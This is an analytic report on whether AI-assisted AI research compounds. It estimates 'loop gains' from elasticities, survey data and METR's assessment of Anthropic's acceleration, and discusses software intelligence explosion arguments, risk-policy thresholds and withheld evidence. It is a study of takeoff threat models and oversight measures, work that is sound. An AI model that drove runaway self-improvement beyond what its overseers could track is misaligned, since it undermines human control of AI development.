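The gains fall from left to right because each system is harder to improve than the last, and rise from top to bottom because each improver is better. In the actual loop, the first improver works on the first system, the second on the second and so on, so the gains are 10, 10.8 and 11.7. The loop compounds because the improvers get better faster than the systems get harder to improve. Tan and colleagues measured three of the four gains for the first two systems and improvers. The first improver gained 10.9 points on the first system and 4.9 on the second, and the second improver gained 7.2 on the second system.

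The budget would have to count the computing used to produce each improver, including all the failed attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that giving two improvers the same number of attempts does not guarantee that they use the same amount of computing. The tests should be new and hidden from the system, and preferably use a measure with no maximum, such as the computing needed to reach a fixed result. Researchers would also have to keep the underlying language model the same or count its improvement as outside help, unless the loop itself produced the new model.

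Researchers could measure the loop gain more directly with Yudkowsky's push test. They would give one of two identical copies of a program extra computing power for one round, then track whether its lead grows or shrinks.

Three runs of each kind were not enough to settle the ignition test. If each of the nine combinations in the table needed 20 runs of 50 attempts, doing them one after another at the pace of Weco's main run would take about two years, though a company with enough computers could do many of the runs at the same time.

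## Whether AI research now speeds itself up enough to compound

Programs that rewrite their own tools are a small part of a larger loop, in which an AI company uses its current models, along with its researchers, computers and data, to develop the next ones. There is good evidence that this loop now speeds up AI research. The best public figures imply a loop gain of about 0.6, which would make progress faster without making it run away. But those figures come from a staff survey and a few rough growth rates, and other published estimates would put the gain anywhere from about 0.1 to above 1.

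### From better algorithms to faster research

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into steps. Researchers find better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. A developer can then train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model helps find the next algorithms.

An elasticity measures the strength of each step as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If a laboratory hires 10% more researchers and finds improvements 5% faster, the elasticity is about 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% better algorithms make a model 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability makes research 0.4% faster, then 1% better algorithms make research 0.8% faster.

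Progress accelerates by itself if efficiency grows by a larger percentage each year even when the company adds no people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this happens when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Research effort combines human work, AI work and the computing power for experiments. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises after a permanent 1% increase in that effort. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The loop gain is the product of the three numbers, and it plays the same role as Burtsev's R.

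### What one extra point of capability must do

To quantify this condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index places models and tests on one scale, so models that took different tests can still be compared. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

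One estimate of the return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort is assumed to have tripled each year too, because the staff of leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If both triple, 1% more research effort goes with 1% more efficiency, so the return is 1.

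They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points and a doubling adds about 4.5. They get this number from how scores rise with the computing power used in training, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the response of research effort to capability. To meet the condition, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. If Anthropic's researchers became 15% more productive when they switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the loop would be at the threshold.

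Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Sixteen increases of 9%, one for each point, compound to about a factor of four. In 2026, Anthropic's research staff also estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold.

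Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold increase is very likely too high, so the average over those 16 points was probably below 9%. But they also think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the average would still be 9%, but each of those nine points would have raised output by about 17%, enough to cross the threshold.

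### A loop gain of about 0.6

Cunningham and colleagues compare 9% with 15% and stop there, but multiplying their numbers gives an estimate of the loop gain. Suppose that a company gains one point from outside the loop, for instance by buying more chips for training. Research effort rises by 9%, and algorithms eventually become 9% more efficient, which adds 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6 of a point. That leads to another 0.36 of a point, then 0.22, and so on. The total is

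1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The compiler's series also applies to a whole company. When growth is steady, the multiplier applies to each year's progress. Let *P* be the points per year that more people and computers would add without help from AI, and let *G* be the total points per year. The loop adds 0.6*G*, so *G* = *P* + 0.6*G*, which gives *G* = 2.5*P*. A company that would gain 6 points a year without AI's help gains 15 with it.

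The compiler's multiplier applies to its speed, which then stays the same. Here the multiplier applies to the rate of progress, so this company would gain 150 points in ten years instead of 60. But the loop still needs its outside inputs to grow. If the company stopped adding people and computers, *P* would fall to zero and progress would keep slowing.

The calculation assumes that all three responses stay constant and have had time to take full effect. It also assumes that the fourfold estimate is accurate and treats it as an increase in all research effort. The table shows how much the answer changes with other published estimates if research effort still triples each year.

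| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Loop gain if AI raises output 1.4-fold | Loop gain if AI raises output 2-fold | Loop gain if AI raises output 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The smaller increases in output come from a METR survey of technical workers, who reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The tenfold growth rate is an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and covers every stage of training. The other two growth rates cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The 0.56 in the middle row was rounded to 0.6 earlier.

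Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share was at the start. If research effort were growing fivefold a year, the same threefold growth in efficiency would mean a lower return on that effort, and the loop gain would fall from 0.56 to 0.38.

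More capable models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. In an extended version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues show that the gains from loops like this one and from algorithms add together, so a loop gain of 0.6 from algorithms would need only another 0.4 from revenue to reach the 1 required for compounding. They expect the revenue loop to take longer, and AI companies still get most of their money from investors.

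### Growth spurts

A loop gain above 1 may not last. AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. The loop gain starts at 1.4. When the second process has become three times as efficient, training as a whole is only 1.5 times as efficient, and the second process uses just a quarter of the remaining computing power. Making it 1% more efficient now cuts the total by about 0.25%, down from 0.5% at the start, so the loop gain has halved to 0.7.

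Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where checking a result takes little time or compute. Testing whether a program runs faster takes minutes, but testing whether a new model design is better may take a large training run.

METR saw AI agents run out of ideas in this way on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had almost stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Human contributors were more expensive at first, but their returns fell much less as spending rose. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes all it can reach and then gains little by searching longer. A more capable model can find improvements that these agents could not, so the result is specific to the agents tested.

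The acceleration could also last but be limited to a narrow set of abilities. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, and at other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at work that requires judgement. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, so it could have a gain above 1 while the rest of the economy changed little.

### The case for acceleration from software alone

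Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all the research that AI companies now pay people to do. They hold the number and speed of computers fixed to see whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. Software here includes algorithms, training data and scaffolds.

Progress would jump at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on the returns to software research. If software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same computers, so progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

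If each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency takes about 1.74 times as much research as the last. But there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.87 times as long. If each doubling of effort produces only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down.

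Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for instance, the computing power needed to run a program with a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Returns in that field are above 1 if the number of researchers took longer than 15 months to double. Across several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, AI that fully automated research could produce far better AI within months, even on the same computers.

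Eth and Davidson's conclusion is closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it seems. In a fully automated laboratory where every doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort, the second and third terms of the condition multiply to 1, so the condition depends only on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1, which is the threshold, while Eth and Davidson put it somewhat higher. The rough loop gain of 0.6 applies when people still do much of the work.

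### Whether researchers need more computers

The main objection to this argument is that researchers also need computers for experiments. Computing power grew along with the number of AI researchers, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson compare with the number of researchers may have come from the extra computers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and only 10% for the final training runs of its released models.

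A laboratory whose computers are already fully occupied might gain very little from doubling its number of researchers, because the new ones would have to wait for computer time. It might still gain a lot if they used the wait to choose better experiments or to learn more from small ones.

A middle case uses the common assumption in economics that a well-run company spends money on each input in proportion to its effect. By one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' review, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Doubling only the number of researchers would then multiply research effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. With the same adjustment, a fourfold increase in staff output would multiply research effort by 1.59, and a loop gain of 0.56 would fall to 0.19. In the fully automated laboratory, the loop gain would fall from 1 to about a third.

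Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many experiments of the same kind. Researchers and experiments have then both doubled, so the loop gain returns to 1. This holds only if experiments can stay the same size, but they may have to grow because some algorithms save more on larger models.

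The evidence on whether AI research now speeds itself up enough to compound is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power changed with their relative prices. If researchers can easily replace computing power, a company should hire more researchers when computing power becomes relatively expensive. Cunningham and colleagues say the results didn't show whether this happens. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

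### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published more figures on its own loop than other companies have. These come from its June 2026 article.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new production code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 | Tracking has gaps, so the true share may be higher |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 | Measures the amount of code, not its value |
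| Staff's own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | – | About 4, March 2026 | The true gain was probably somewhat lower |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3, May 2025 | About 52, April 2026 | Depends on how much waste the starting code contains |

Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Engineers now also do work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of error, which an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. These fixes were useful, but that doesn't mean they brought the next model forward by four years.

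The fourfold estimate is the median answer of 130 research employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this estimate means Anthropic gets as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, at the same quality, in meetings as well as in coding. The article calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

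In the last test, each new Claude model tries to speed up the same training code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 3 times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. Claude Mythos 5 later reached almost 70 times, according to Data Science Dojo. The smaller jump from 52 to 70 may mean that progress on this kind of task is slowing, or only that the code has little waste left to remove.

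None of these figures measures the loop gain. The first three describe how much AI contributes at a given time, or how much that contribution has changed, but not how much better the next model becomes as a result. A constant fourfold speed-up, like the tenfold one in Ord's example, would make progress faster but wouldn't make it accelerate.

The speed-up test compares successive models, but each one starts from the same code, and its improvements aren't used to train its successor. Models could keep doing better on the test without affecting the rest of the loop. To calculate a loop gain from any of these figures, researchers would need to know how much an extra unit of capability adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate, and how much that extra research adds to capability.

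Anthropic's article also describes what limits its loop. As Claude wrote more code, staff review became a bottleneck, so Anthropic added an automatic reviewer. People still choose which problems to work on. To test Claude's judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked different models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

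### Progress at twice the old pace

The most direct measurement so far is of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR and that METR does not accept payment for such work.

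METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

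The acceleration is easier to see when the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone would also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Newer internal models make that explanation less likely.

AI progress can accelerate even when AI isn't speeding up the research, since people can invent a new kind of model without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. METR tentatively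 guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

We can estimate a rough loop gain from METR's figures if we assume that AI gave no help before and that the pace has now settled. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Setting 1/(1 − *s*) equal to 1.8 gives a loop gain of 0.44, not far from the 0.56 from the staff survey.

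The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI gave some help before October 2025 and the pace may still be rising. The formula also gives a gain below 1 for any pace, because it assumes that the loop has settled, and a loop with a gain above 1 never settles. Even with a gain of 1.2, progress would reach twice its old pace as it accelerated. To tell whether the gain is above or below 1, METR would have to check whether the pace levels off while tracking growth in the company's staff and computing power.

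Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The size of the acceleration had surprised many people who follow the field. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. Effective computing power combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency.

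Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model had not crossed the threshold. In August, a public risk report described the effect of AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version said the overall effect was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

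By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. These thresholds concern the pace of research, which can double whether the loop gain is 0.5 or 1.5, so a doubling doesn't establish that acceleration compounds. Cotra's post adds that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds".

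Better tests may not settle this soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies have a commercial reason to keep these figures private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said this was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.
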